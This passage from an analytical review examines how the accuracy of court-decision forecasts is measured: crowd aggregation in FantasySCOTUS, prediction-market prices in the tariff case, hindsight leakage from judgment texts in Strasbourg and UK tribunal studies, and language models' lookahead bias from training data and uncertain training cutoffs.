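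The league's higher scores don't show that amateurs predict better than specialists, because the 2002 experts made their predictions before oral argument and the league's players could hear it first. The players also had months longer to decide, the league pooled their predictions, and the justices were different. Blackman thinks the present Court is more predictable.

### Choosing a rule for combining the crowd

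A crowd's accuracy depends on the method used to combine its predictions. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) tested 277,201 such methods on FantasySCOTUS data from October Terms 2011 to 2016. The data covered 425 cases and 7,284 players, most of whom predicted few cases and soon left. In an average term, a player predicted between 6 and 12 cases out of 65 to 82. Only six players took part in all six terms.

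A typical rule works like this for a given case:

1. Take each player's last prediction for each justice.
2. Drop players who have predicted fewer than a set number of earlier cases.
3. Rank the rest by their accuracy on earlier cases and keep a set number from the top.
4. Average their predictions for each justice, perhaps giving more weight to higher-ranked players.
5. Predict the outcome from the resulting votes.

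| Rule | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Follow the most accurate player so far | 65.7% |
| Simple majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Follow the most accurate player with at least five earlier cases | 72.8% |
| Average over all 277,201 rules | about 74% |
| Best rule | 80.8% |

The best rule keeps the top 22 players among those with at least five earlier cases. It gives the player ranked *r* a weight of exp(−0.1*r*), so the eleventh-ranked player counts 37% as much as the first.

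Katz and colleagues describe the 80.8% as the result of an out-of-sample simulation, meaning a test on cases not used to build the forecast. This is only partly true. For each case, the rule ranked players using only earlier decisions, as a real forecaster would have to. But the researchers chose this rule, with its 22 players, five cases and weight of 0.1, because it scored highest across all 425 cases, which nobody could have known in October 2011.

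When researchers try so many rules, the best score can be largely due to luck. As an extreme example, suppose every rule had a true accuracy of 74% and their errors were independent. The luckiest of 277,201 such rules would then score about 83% on 425 cases. The real rules reuse the same players' predictions, so their errors overlap heavily and luck must have added less than this, though how much less is unknown. The researchers could have found out by choosing the best rule on the first three terms and scoring it on the last three.

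Katz and colleagues' broader finding is more secure. All but eight of the rules beat always predicting reversal, and they argue that a modeler could easily have guessed a good one, such as following the ten best players with at least ten cases each. Weighting players by their track record seems to help, since the simple majority beat the always-reverse rule by less than two percentage points. For someone choosing a rule in advance, about 74% is a fairer estimate of expected accuracy than 80.8%.

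Katz and colleagues kept each player's last prediction made before midnight on the date of decision. The Court releases opinions at about 10 a.m., so if the cutoff was midnight at the end of that day, a player could have entered a result that was already public. The league's current rules prevent this by closing predictions when the decision is released.

### Market prices in the tariff case

Prediction markets solve one problem with the league because their prices can express degrees of confidence. A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance expects to profit by paying 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and such purchases push the price up. Observers therefore read a price of 40 cents as a probability of about 40%.

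In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the market price of a government win stayed mostly between 35% and 50% in the two months before argument, and neither side's brief changed it much. It was about 40% on the morning of the hearing, 5 November 2025. As Justices Barrett, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh questioned the government's reading of the statute, the price fell to 21% on Kalshi, according to Kalshi's *Trump tariff odds collapse during Supreme Court hearing*. It was about 25% after the hearing, and the government lost in February 2026.

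The forecasts of 40% and 25% could both have been right when traders made them. Suppose the hearing had a two-in-three chance of lowering the government's chance of winning to 25% and a one-in-three chance of raising it to 70%. The correct forecast before the hearing would then be 40%. Comparing a model's forecast from before the hearing with a market price from after it would penalize the model for not knowing how the hearing went.

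Market prices also move for no obvious reason. In Econbrowser's *Betting on Noise?* (2025), an economics blogger asked why the government's chances had fallen to 35% before the argument. The only news the blogger could find was that Trump had said he would not attend.

Published accounts of the price are unreliable too. Fox Business' *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%* reported a fall of 20 points to 25% on Kalshi, which implies a starting price of 45%. Kalshi's article described a drop of nearly 36 points to 21%, which implies a starting price of about 57%. Kalshi may have meant a fall of 36 *percent*, from about 33%, which would fit the price that Econbrowser reported. An evaluator should take prices from the exchange's timestamped trading records, not from news stories.

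### Why the tariff ruling cannot show calibration

The government lost, but a single outcome can't show whether 25% was the right forecast. To check calibration, an evaluator has to collect many cases with similar prices. Among 100 independent cases priced at 25%, the event should happen in about 25, though luck could easily make that 17 or 33. The Supreme Court hears so few cases that collecting 100 at that price would take years, even if every case had a market.

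A single case can't show whether traders improved their forecast over time, either. The price on Kalshi later rose to nearly 32% while the ruling was still pending, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market traders bet against Trump's tariffs as Supreme Court ruling looms*. The later price had a squared error of about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the price just after argument, but the traders may still have been right to raise it.

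Researchers can test large numbers of markets on other subjects. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined 2,500 markets on platforms including Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt. They found Polymarket the least accurate and Kalshi the next least accurate, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* These results are a reason not to treat a market price as the true probability, but they don't show how accurate the exchanges are on court cases.

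A market can also be accurate because of inside knowledge rather than good forecasting. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* points out that the surest way to move a price toward the right answer is for someone who already knows it to trade. There is no evidence that anyone inside the Court traded on the tariff case, but a price from the close of argument day is still a safer benchmark than one from January because it predates the justices' vote.

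### Matching what people and models know

Stiglitz says his model's results are "not strictly comparable" with the FantasySCOTUS crowd's. The model uses only the lower-court decision, briefs and argument transcript, while the crowd's members predict under much looser conditions.

| | League players and traders | A model frozen at argument | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | May read press reports, expert opinion and other people's forecasts | Sees only the case documents | People |
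| Revision | Until the decision | None | People |
| Length of the wait | Can watch it grow | Excluded | People |
| Choice of cases | May skip any case | Forecasts all of them | People |
| Past cases | Remember a limited number | Trained on every case in the data set | Model |

Commentary doesn't always help forecasters. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, about police use of cellphone-location records. After argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to permit the warrants police use to get such records. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, which one later account called somewhat surprising. A forecaster who relied on the press report might have done worse than one who never saw it.

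Skipping cases can change a forecaster's score a good deal. In 2011 Blackman's league compared its crowd with Tom Goldstein of SCOTUSblog on the last 14 cases of the term. The crowd got 11 right (79%) and Goldstein got nine (64%), according to *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (2011) on Josh Blackman's blog. But Goldstein made no prediction in two of the cases, and the league included them in his total. He got 75% of the other 12 right. A fair comparison would use the crowd's score on the same 12.

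When comparing models with humans, the choice of people matters as much as the conditions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, most of them unrelated to courts. The best models appeared to have better Brier scores than the site's crowd, but did significantly worse than a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

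An evaluator can give the model and the human forecasters the same information in two ways. The first is to compare the model only with league predictions or market prices that existed when the argument ended. The second is to let the model update its forecasts as the weeks pass, with access to the same news as the forecasters. The model may then find the market price and copy it, so matching the market's accuracy would no longer show that it could analyse the case.

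Without such matching, a comparison can still be informative if the side with less information wins. Stiglitz's model beat the crowd on cases in OT2024, and luck could explain that lead, but the crowd's extra information can't. The crowd did better on individual votes, which might reflect the players' better judgment or only the extra weeks of news they could read before their final predictions.

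## Prediction from text written after the decision

Stiglitz could build a model on briefs and argument transcripts because the US Supreme Court publishes them. Most courts publish little besides their judgments, so researchers who want thousands of cases usually work from those. They remove the verdict, give a model the judge's account of the facts, and ask which side won. Some models have scored above 90% on this task. But the judge wrote that account while or after deciding the case, so a lawyer with a pending case doesn't have it.

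### How the facts carry the verdict

The "facts" section of a judgment reflects choices the judge made in deciding the case, so it shouldn't be treated as what everyone knew before the trial, as Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. Each side gives its own account and revises it in response to the other's. Witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. Where accounts conflict, the judge decides which to believe, and then records only the facts that matter under the legal rules the judge has chosen to apply.

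*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese dispute over a restaurant lease. The landlord claimed about 142,000 yuan and submitted evidence that the tenant was still there on 7 July 2023. The tenant submitted a closure application and a chat record that put the move-out date at 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed the June rent, and awarded about 35,800 yuan. Before the ruling, a forecaster would have had to guess which date the judge would accept, but a model that reads the judge's findings already has the answer.

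The wording can also indicate the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from British employment cases. Some phrases state the result outright, such as "was unfairly dismissed". Others imply it, as when a judge writes that evidence was "not accepted" or that a party "failed to establish" an allegation. Claimants don't describe their cases this way when they file them.

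Even with such phrases deleted, the text still reflects the judge's choice of what to include. A judge who rejects a claim because it came too late may write a page about dates and one line about the alleged mistreatment. A model could learn that judgments full of dates tend to go against the claimant, even if every sentence in them is neutral.

Some tools require users to supply part of the verdict. Medvedeva and McBride describe a decision tree for fair-trial complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against European states. To apply the tree to a new case, the user must answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority.

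### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that researchers had been calling prediction:

- *Outcome identification* means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment.
- *Outcome-based judgment categorisation* means sorting judgments by outcome, using text from the judgment but not the verdict itself.
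- *Outcome forecasting* means predicting the verdict from material that existed before the court reached it.

Identification is useful for counting, for example, how often courts order evictions. Categorisation may show which facts tend to go with which results. Neither helps someone with a pending case. The confusion comes partly from machine learning, where "prediction" means assigning a label to an example the model hasn't seen, even if the event is long past. In *Legal Judgement Prediction for UK Courts*, for instance, Strickson and De La Iglesia define their task as predicting an outcome "given only the case document".

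Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them (7%) used data suitable for forecasting, seven with text and five with coded facts. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private. The reviewers relied on each paper's description of its own data. Their count of 12 may be too high, because the five coded-fact studies include the Supreme Court models by Katz's and Kaufman's teams, which used some variables that coders take from the opinion.

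The 12 papers reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. Of the other papers, one reported 99% for French courts and another 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. Kapoor and colleagues summarise the problem as models "predicting" a verdict from text that contains it, which is identification. But the survey found that categorisation was more common, since most systems used the facts section, sometimes with the court's reasoning.

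Splitting the cases by date does not turn categorisation into forecasting. A Ukrainian dataset, *ua case outcome 6m*, puts earlier decisions in the training set and later ones in the test set, but the input for each test case is still the facts section of the decision the model is supposed to predict.

### The Strasbourg study of 2016

The European Court of Human Rights publishes its judgments online, with separate sections for the facts, the law and the outcome. This makes the judgments convenient to study, and researchers tried to predict the court's decisions in at least 27 of the 171 papers in the survey.

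In the best-known early attempt, from 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a model on the text of European Court of Human Rights judgments about three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights: Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life). The model classified judgments by whether the Court had found a violation, and was right 79% of the time. That figure measures how well it sorted existing judgments, although *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* describes the system as one that takes a new petition and predicts the Court's decision.

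In 2018, Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell criticised the study in a law journal. The worry, as Watson and colleagues summarise it, is that a model trained on judgments may learn how judges justify their decisions afterwards rather than what leads to them. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) points out that the input still included some of the Court's own arguments, which referred to the outcome. Part of the 79% may therefore have come from identifying the outcome in the text.

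Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling corrected this in a later study and got an average accuracy of 75% across nine articles. Accuracy fell when they tested the model on judgments from years after those in its training data. A model given only the judges' surnames still reached 65%, ten points below the model given the text of the judgments.

### What 200 phrases can predict

Watson and colleagues tried to measure how much models depend on revealing phrases by removing them. Their cases come from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often settles several claims, so a worker may win on unpaid wages but lose on discrimination. The team collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments and labelled each as a win for the claimant, a loss, or "other", such as an order to submit more evidence. DeepSeek, a language model, labelled the 32,030 training claims,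 and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. The team kept all claims from the same case together in either the training set or the test set.

For each claim, the prediction models received only a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts about 80 words long. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments. Its prompt was designed to keep out the outcome, but for 289 of the test claims, about a quarter, at least one of two human annotators thought the text gave away the outcome.

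The team reports its results as macro-F1, a score that penalises a model for ignoring the rarer outcomes. It takes three steps:

1. For each outcome, calculate the *precision* (how many of the model's predictions of that outcome are correct) and the *recall* (how many of the claims that really ended that way the model finds).
2. Combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.
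3. Average the F1 scores over all the outcomes, giving each outcome equal weight.

A rule that predicts a loss for every claimant has an accuracy of 48.8%, because about 48.8% of the claims were losses. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 is 66 for losses but zero for wins and for "other", so its macro-F1 is only 22. Real models can be almost as uneven. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes a leading model with an F1 of 75 on positive outcomes and 10 on negative ones.

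The best model in the tribunal study, which scored 62.3, was simple. It looked for 5,000 three-word phrases and learned how strongly each pointed to a win, a loss or "other". When DeepSeek predicted the outcomes itself, it scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. Two PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 51 from the same summaries, but their instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each claim, so their score is a weak benchmark for human expertise.

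All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on claims with leaks than on claims without them. The exception used only single words, so it could not treat "claimant failed to" as a unit.

The team then asked DeepSeek which of the 5,000 phrases plausibly disclosed the outcome, without showing it how the phrase model had weighted them. DeepSeek picked 200, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The team ran the phrase model with and without those 200 phrases.

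| Phrases used in training | Phrases used in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.1 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.9 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.6 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that models use phrases that reveal the outcome when the text contains them, but that the rest of the text is still useful for prediction. They think researchers can keep using judgments if they check the texts for such phrases.

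Both conclusions depend on the list of 200, whose accuracy is doubtful. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, or 16 of 30, which is barely better than a coin toss. The team argues that the list doesn't need to be precise as long as it catches many of the strongest clues.

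Some phrases on the list may not be leaks. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" counted strongly towards a win, but an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, and the claimant knows the type on the day of filing. If such claims usually succeed, an honest forecaster can use that fact.

A rough calculation supports this suspicion. If the leaks were spread evenly over the three outcomes, a model that got every leaking claim right and guessed blindly on the rest could not reach a macro-F1 much above 54. The 200 phrases alone gave a score of 56.1, so they probably also helped with claims where the annotators saw no leak. Either the annotators missed some leaks, or some of the phrases carry information that was available before the decision.

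The list probably misses other leaks. Deleting "claimant failed to" does not delete overlapping phrases such as "the claimant failed", unless they are on the list too. Deleting phrases also doesn't change which facts the judge chose to record. The score of 61.6 therefore shows that the model doesn't need these 200 phrases, but not how well it would do on documents written before the decision.

The drops in the score are also small for a test of this size, and chance could explain much of either one. If macro-F1 behaved like accuracy, the drop from 62.3 to 60.9 would amount to about 16 of the 1,128 claims, and the drop from 62.3 to 61.6 would amount to about eight.

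A better test would use the claimant's initial claim form and the employer's response, but researchers can rarely get them. Medvedeva and McBride accept that developers may train models on judgments if nothing else is available, but they insist that the test must use material from before the decision.

### The same Strasbourg cases before and after judgment

The Strasbourg court is one of the few that make such a test possible. It dismisses most applications early but "communicates" some 15–20% to the government concerned. The resulting document, called a communicated case, contains a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them and the Court's questions to the government. In a Hungarian case from 2014, for example, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court publishes these documents, often years before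 it decides the case.

Medvedeva and colleagues trained some models on the communicated cases and others on the facts sections written for the same cases at the end of the proceedings. Each model predicted whether the Court found at least one violation. The training cases came from earlier years than the test cases. The team used a support vector machine (SVM), which weighs words and short phrases, and two models based on BERT, an early kind of language model. In each cell below, the first number is the macro-F1 from communicated cases and the second is the macro-F1 from the final facts.

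| Year of decision | SVM | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 64 / 75 | 66 / 82 | 58 / 82 |
| 2017 | 65 / 78 | 66 / 84 | 64 / 84 |
| 2018 | 66 / 78 | 67 / 83 | 64 / 86 |
| 2019 | 65 / 79 | 64 / 92 | 60 / 90 |
| 2020 | 61 / 62 | 60 / 56 | 57 / 57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored 11 to 30 points higher on the final facts than on the communicated cases. On the final facts, both BERT models clearly beat the SVM in each of those years. On the communicated cases, H-BERT was about level with the SVM and LEGAL-BERT was worse. A researcher who tested only on judgments would have mistaken the newer models' advantage in categorising the Court's judgments for a large advantage in predicting them.

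In 2020 the gap disappeared because the scores on the final facts fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the texts, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, but could not explain the drop. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 67% of that year's 509 cases, better than any model did with either kind of text. In their survey, Medvedeva and McBride quote only H-BERT's scores for 2019, 92 and 64, which are among the furthest apart in the table.

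### Leakage or missing information

Hindsight may not explain all of H-BERT's 28-point gain from using the final facts in 2019. A communicated case gives the applicant's side, while the final facts also cover the government's side and what the Court's investigation found. Some of that information existed before the ruling, and an honest forecaster could have used it.

Suppose an evaluator could also test the model on the complete record as it stood on the day before the decision. Call the score from the judgment *J*, the score from the complete record *R* and the score from the early filing *E*. Then

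*J* − *E* = (*J* − *R*) + (*R* − *E*)

The first part, *J* − *R*, is the effect of leakage, and the second, *R* − *E*, is the effect of missing information. For H-BERT in 2019, *J* was 92 and *E* was 64. Leakage would account for 24 of the 28 points if *R* were 68, but only seven if *R* were 85. The Strasbourg study did not measure *R*.

Medvedeva and colleagues did rule out text length as the explanation for the difference in scores. The final facts averaged about 2,000 words and the communicated cases about 1,800, so they trimmed the final facts to match and retested the SVM. Its score went from 79 to 83 for 2019 and from 78 to 77 for 2018. They take this as a sign that the ruling affects how the Court writes up the facts. But a shorter account can still include the government's side, so the test is little evidence on whether missing information explains the difference.

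H-BERT's 92 does look suspicious for another reason. The model read only the first eight facts in each document, and no more than about a hundred words of each. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening facts are generally about the procedure and the applicant, and that the events behind the complaint tend to come later. The model may therefore be using something other than the merits of the case, possibly the type of document. The team counted cases that the Court had found inadmissible on the merits as "no violation", and those cases end in an admissibility decision instead of a judgment. If the two types of document open differently, a model could learn to tell them apart and get many outcomes right.

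Other results suggest that missing information matters too. On communicated cases from 2019, the SVM had an F1 of 73 for violations but only 57 for non-violations. With the final facts, it scored about 80 for both. A model given only the applicant's complaint would probably have trouble recognising the cases that the government won, though part of the difference arises because violations were more common.

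It can be hard to tell whether a piece of information is fair to use in a forecast or already reflects the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an American study of misconduct complaints against attorneys, in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate. The best F1 was 52 from the text of the complaint and 55 with details such as the attorney's history. It rose to 70 when the researchers added codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations. The codes existed before the decision, so a forecaster could fairly use them. But staff may already be judging how serious an allegation is when they code it, in which case the codes contain part of the decision.

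Liu and colleagues tried to predict the missing information. They divide a judge's work into finding the facts and applying the law. In the first step, which they call legal fact prediction, a model reads the plaintiff's claims and both sides' evidence and predicts what facts the judge will find. It then uses those predicted facts to predict the judgment. The team tested this on 657 Chinese civil cases, in which courts had fully supported 39% of the claims, partly supported 38% and rejected 23%.

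| Input, in addition to the claims | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of four general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 50.7% | 50.8% | 46.7% |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 51.5% | 52.6% | 48.2% |
| Facts found by the judge | 55.8% | 56.4% | 50.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that predicted facts closed 38.5% of the performance gap between using the evidence alone and using judge-found facts, but the gap was only 3.7 percentage points, so the gain was 1.4 points. Two models fine-tuned for legal work did worse with predicted facts than with the evidence alone.

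The gap may be so much smaller than in Strasbourg because the lists of evidence came from text written after the decision. The team had GPT-4o extract them from the judgments, and left out judgments that described the evidence too vaguely. The judge's summary of the evidence could contain hindsight, which would raise the scores in the first row, but it also lacked much of the detail in the original documents, which would lower them.

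The order of the evidence also affected the forecasts in the experiment. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff 2% of the time when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and 18% of the time when the defendant's did. The true share was 17%. The same problem would affect real filings, because an evaluator who replaces a judgment with the parties' own documents has to put them in some order.

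### Forecasts from filings

All seven text-based studies that passed Medvedeva and McBride's review used documents from before the decision. Two relied on lower-court judgments, including *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022), which covers Brazilian federal courts. A lower court's judgment is written after that court decides but before the appeal is decided, so it is a legitimate input for predicting the appeal but not the lower court's own ruling. Another of the seven, *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022), used plaintiffs' claims in US class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a large group.

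| What the study predicted | Text it used | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg decisions (2020 study) | Communicated cases | 75% accuracy |
| Strasbourg decisions (2021 study) | Communicated cases | 65–68% accuracy |
| US class actions | Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| US civil motions | Complaints | 61% accuracy |
| German tax appeals | Lower-court decisions | F1 of 57 |
| Brazilian federal appeals | Lower-court decisions | Correlation of 0.37 |
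| US court rulings | Legal briefs | Correlation of 0.48 |

The scores come from the survey, and the correlations are Matthews coefficients, which are 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. These results are far below the 98% and 99% that other papers got from judgments, but again two effects contribute to the difference. Claims, complaints and briefs typically give one side's view, so the models had less information than a well-informed lawyer would have.

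A much larger study, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), gives models the filings of both sides. It uses 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 American civil cases begun between 1996 and 2022. Each time a new document arrives, the model estimates the chances that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle.

The team took several precautions to keep later information out. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the model on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the rest. When the model looks up similar past cases and the records of the judge and law firms, it uses only cases that had ended before the current one began. However, the language model the team used to summarise the filings may have learned during its training how some of these old cases ended.

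The model predicted the right outcome for 61% of about 140,000 test documents. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been right for 45%. A forecaster might not have known to pick settlement, because plaintiffs' losses were the most common outcome in the full sample. A simpler version, which used only basic facts such as the type of court, the area of law and the kinds of parties, got 58%. The text, the similar past cases and the records of judges and law firms added only three percentage points.

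The 61% is a share of documents, so a lawsuit with 70 filings counts ten times as much as one with seven. Longer cases were harder to predict, so the result might have been better if each case had counted once. When the model gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast.

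Lera and colleagues also found that, among cases of the same length, forecasts did not become more certain as the parties filed more documents and the court ruled on motions. If the same is true in Strasbourg, the complete record would help models little, and most of the Strasbourg gap would be leakage. But an American case file often includes the defendant's answer from an early stage, whereas a communicated case gives only the applicant's account, so the government's reply might well help a model more than another motion does in a US lawsuit.

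## Language models that have already seen the outcome

Giving a language model only the filings from before a decision does not remove hindsight it gained in training. A 2026 model given the briefs from a case decided in 2019 was probably trained on the ruling.

### How pretraining stores an outcome

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next word or word fragment across a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text that actually came next more likely. If the collection includes the tariff opinion, the adjustments make "affirmed" a little more likely after text about *V.O.S. Selections* and the Federal Circuit. The weights don't record which text changed them or when it was written, so developers can't simply remove what a model learned from text written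 after a given date.

The result of a case can reach the model through several kinds of text:

- *The opinion.* The Court posts it online, and legal databases and casebooks copy it.
- *News and commentary.* A news story often puts the parties and the result in one sentence, while an opinion may spread them over many pages.
- *Later cases.* Judges who cite a case often summarise its holding in parentheses. If they cite a lower-court ruling, they normally add what happened on appeal, so a brief that cites the Federal Circuit's tariff ruling today should say that the Supreme Court affirmed it.
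- *Writing about where the Court went next.* In 2024 the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. A model that trained on text about this change has a hint about how the justices would have voted in an agency case from 2021, even if it never came across that case.

The same thing happens in finance. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company that announces a loan. The training text may include both the announcement and later articles about the jump in the share price, so the model learns the two together.

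The test question doesn't have to appear in the training text for the outcome to leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes later events as a common cause of both the outcome and the writing about it. Tools that search the training data for copies of test questions will mostly miss this kind of leak.

Zhang and Stadie also deliberately leaked outcomes to a model to measure the effect. They took two copies of an open model and trained both further on 95 million tokens of text, which included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's reports stated how the questions had turned out. For questions with no reports, the two copies had almost the same Brier score. The score improved by about 0.01 with one report that stated the outcome, by about 0.04 with 16, and by 0.063 with 64. A Supreme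 Court decision that makes the news is covered in far more than 64 articles.

A model doesn't need to remember the answer fully to benefit. Suppose *H* is the honest forecast, *Y* is the outcome (0 or 1), and the leak pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *H* to *Y*:

Forecast = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wY*

The remaining error is (1 − *w*)(*H* − *Y*). Squaring it and subtracting it from the honest squared error shows how much the leak improves the Brier score:

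Improvement = *w*(2 − *w*) × (*H* − *Y*)²

Suppose an honest forecaster gave the government a 40% chance of winning the tariff case. The government lost, so the squared error is 0.16. A leak with *w* = 0.5 would lower the forecast to 20% and the squared error to 0.04. That is a three-quarters reduction in error, and 20% still looks like a cautious forecast.

The formula also implies that leaks help most with surprising results, where (*H* − *Y*)² is large. In the experiment with 64 reports, the improvement was 0.128 for the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 for the easiest. The formula is only a rough guide for the hardest fifth, where it predicted an even larger improvement. In court forecasting, this means contamination matters most in upsets, which are also where a good forecaster would stand out from a simple rule.

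### Remembering a case and knowing what came later

Economists call this problem lookahead bias. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) define it by splitting an outcome into a part that is predictable from the information available on the forecast date and an unpredictable remainder, ε. No honest forecast can be correlated with ε, so a model whose predictions are correlated with it must be using later information.

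This suggests testing models on events that nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa gave Meta's Llama 2 extracts from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019 and asked it to predict each firm's risks for 2020. The prompt told the model to use only information up to the call, but 6.8% of the answers included "COVID-19", a term that did not exist when the calls took place.

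Their second test used close elections to the US House of Representatives. The model picked the winner 70–80% of the time, even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%. This result is less convincing than it looks, because Sarkar and Vafa downloaded the candidates' biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and do not say that they used versions from before each election. A biography updated after the election might mention that the candidate sits in Congress, which would leak the outcome through the input as well as through the model's training.

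Both tests mainly detect recall of particular events, and a model's general knowledge of a period is harder to detect. Sarkar and Vafa looked for it by counting answers that mentioned "pandemic", "disease outbreak" or "supply chain". The share rose from 19.7% of answers about 2019 to 26.6% of answers about 2020. But the share mentioning either of the first two terms rose from 2.2% to 8.0%, which could account for most of the increase.

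Zhang and Stadie's experiment unintentionally gives better evidence. The planted reports gave "No" as the outcome 83% of the time, and the model that read them began to lean towards "No" even on questions the reports didn't cover. A model could similarly learn that the Court reversed unusually often in a certain term, or that one justice had started to side with the liberals in criminal cases. It could then use this knowledge in a backtest on any case from that period. Removing the case's name wouldn't prevent this, because the knowledge isn't tied to a name.

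Hindsight can affect even a collection of text that ends before the forecast date. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a set of old articles about companies that are still in business, which would make small firms look safer than they were. Similarly, a set of old lower-court opinions chosen because judges still cite them would probably contain too few of the rulings that higher courts later reversed.

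### Why the training cutoff is only approximate

Using only cases decided after a model's training cutoff may not prevent this, because the published cutoff date is not exact. Developers don't publish it for this purpose, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, and a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it. Some developers give no date.

A model also doesn't have a single cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source can end far from the reported cutoff date. One reason is that a web archive collected in one year includes many pages from earlier years. Another is that developers' attempts to remove duplicates can leave several old versions of the same page in the data. A model might therefore have up-to-date news but an old copy of a legal encyclopedia.

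*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about dated events. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it lists a declared cutoff of July 2024 but found that reliable knowledge ended around September 2023. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. A measured date like this marks where knowledge becomes thin, so the training text could still include a famous ruling from early 2024.

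Researchers don't always agree even on the declared date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2024 for the same model. The Court decided *Trump v. United States*, on presidential immunity, on 1 July 2024, so the one-month difference determines whether that case counts as unseen.

Training after the main pretraining run can also move the cutoff. The pretraining data for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, according to Sarkar and Vafa, but the data used to tune it into a chatbot ran to July 2023. Almost every argued decision of October Term 2022 was issued between those dates, including the June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. An evaluator can't rule out that the tuning data included information about these cases.

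A finished product may have even more recent information, because its developer can put facts into the system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before a user's question) or let the model search the web. An evaluator should therefore test a fixed version of the model with search turned off. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends treating the release date as the latest possible cutoff, since developers rarely change a version's weights after releasing it. Using the release date is safer but leaves fewer cases to test.

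Small errors in a model's stated training cutoff matter more for the Supreme Court than for most subjects because the Court issues so many of its decisions at the end of the term. If a developer gave a cutoff of April 2026 for a model whose data ran to early July, an evaluator could wrongly treat more than half the decisions of October Term 2025 as unseen.

### Asking for the result with only the case name

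The simplest memory test gives a model only a case's name, citation and year, and requires it to identify whether the court affirmed or reversed. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study of how often language models invent legal facts, uses this test. Without facts or arguments to analyse, the model should do well only if it remembers the case.

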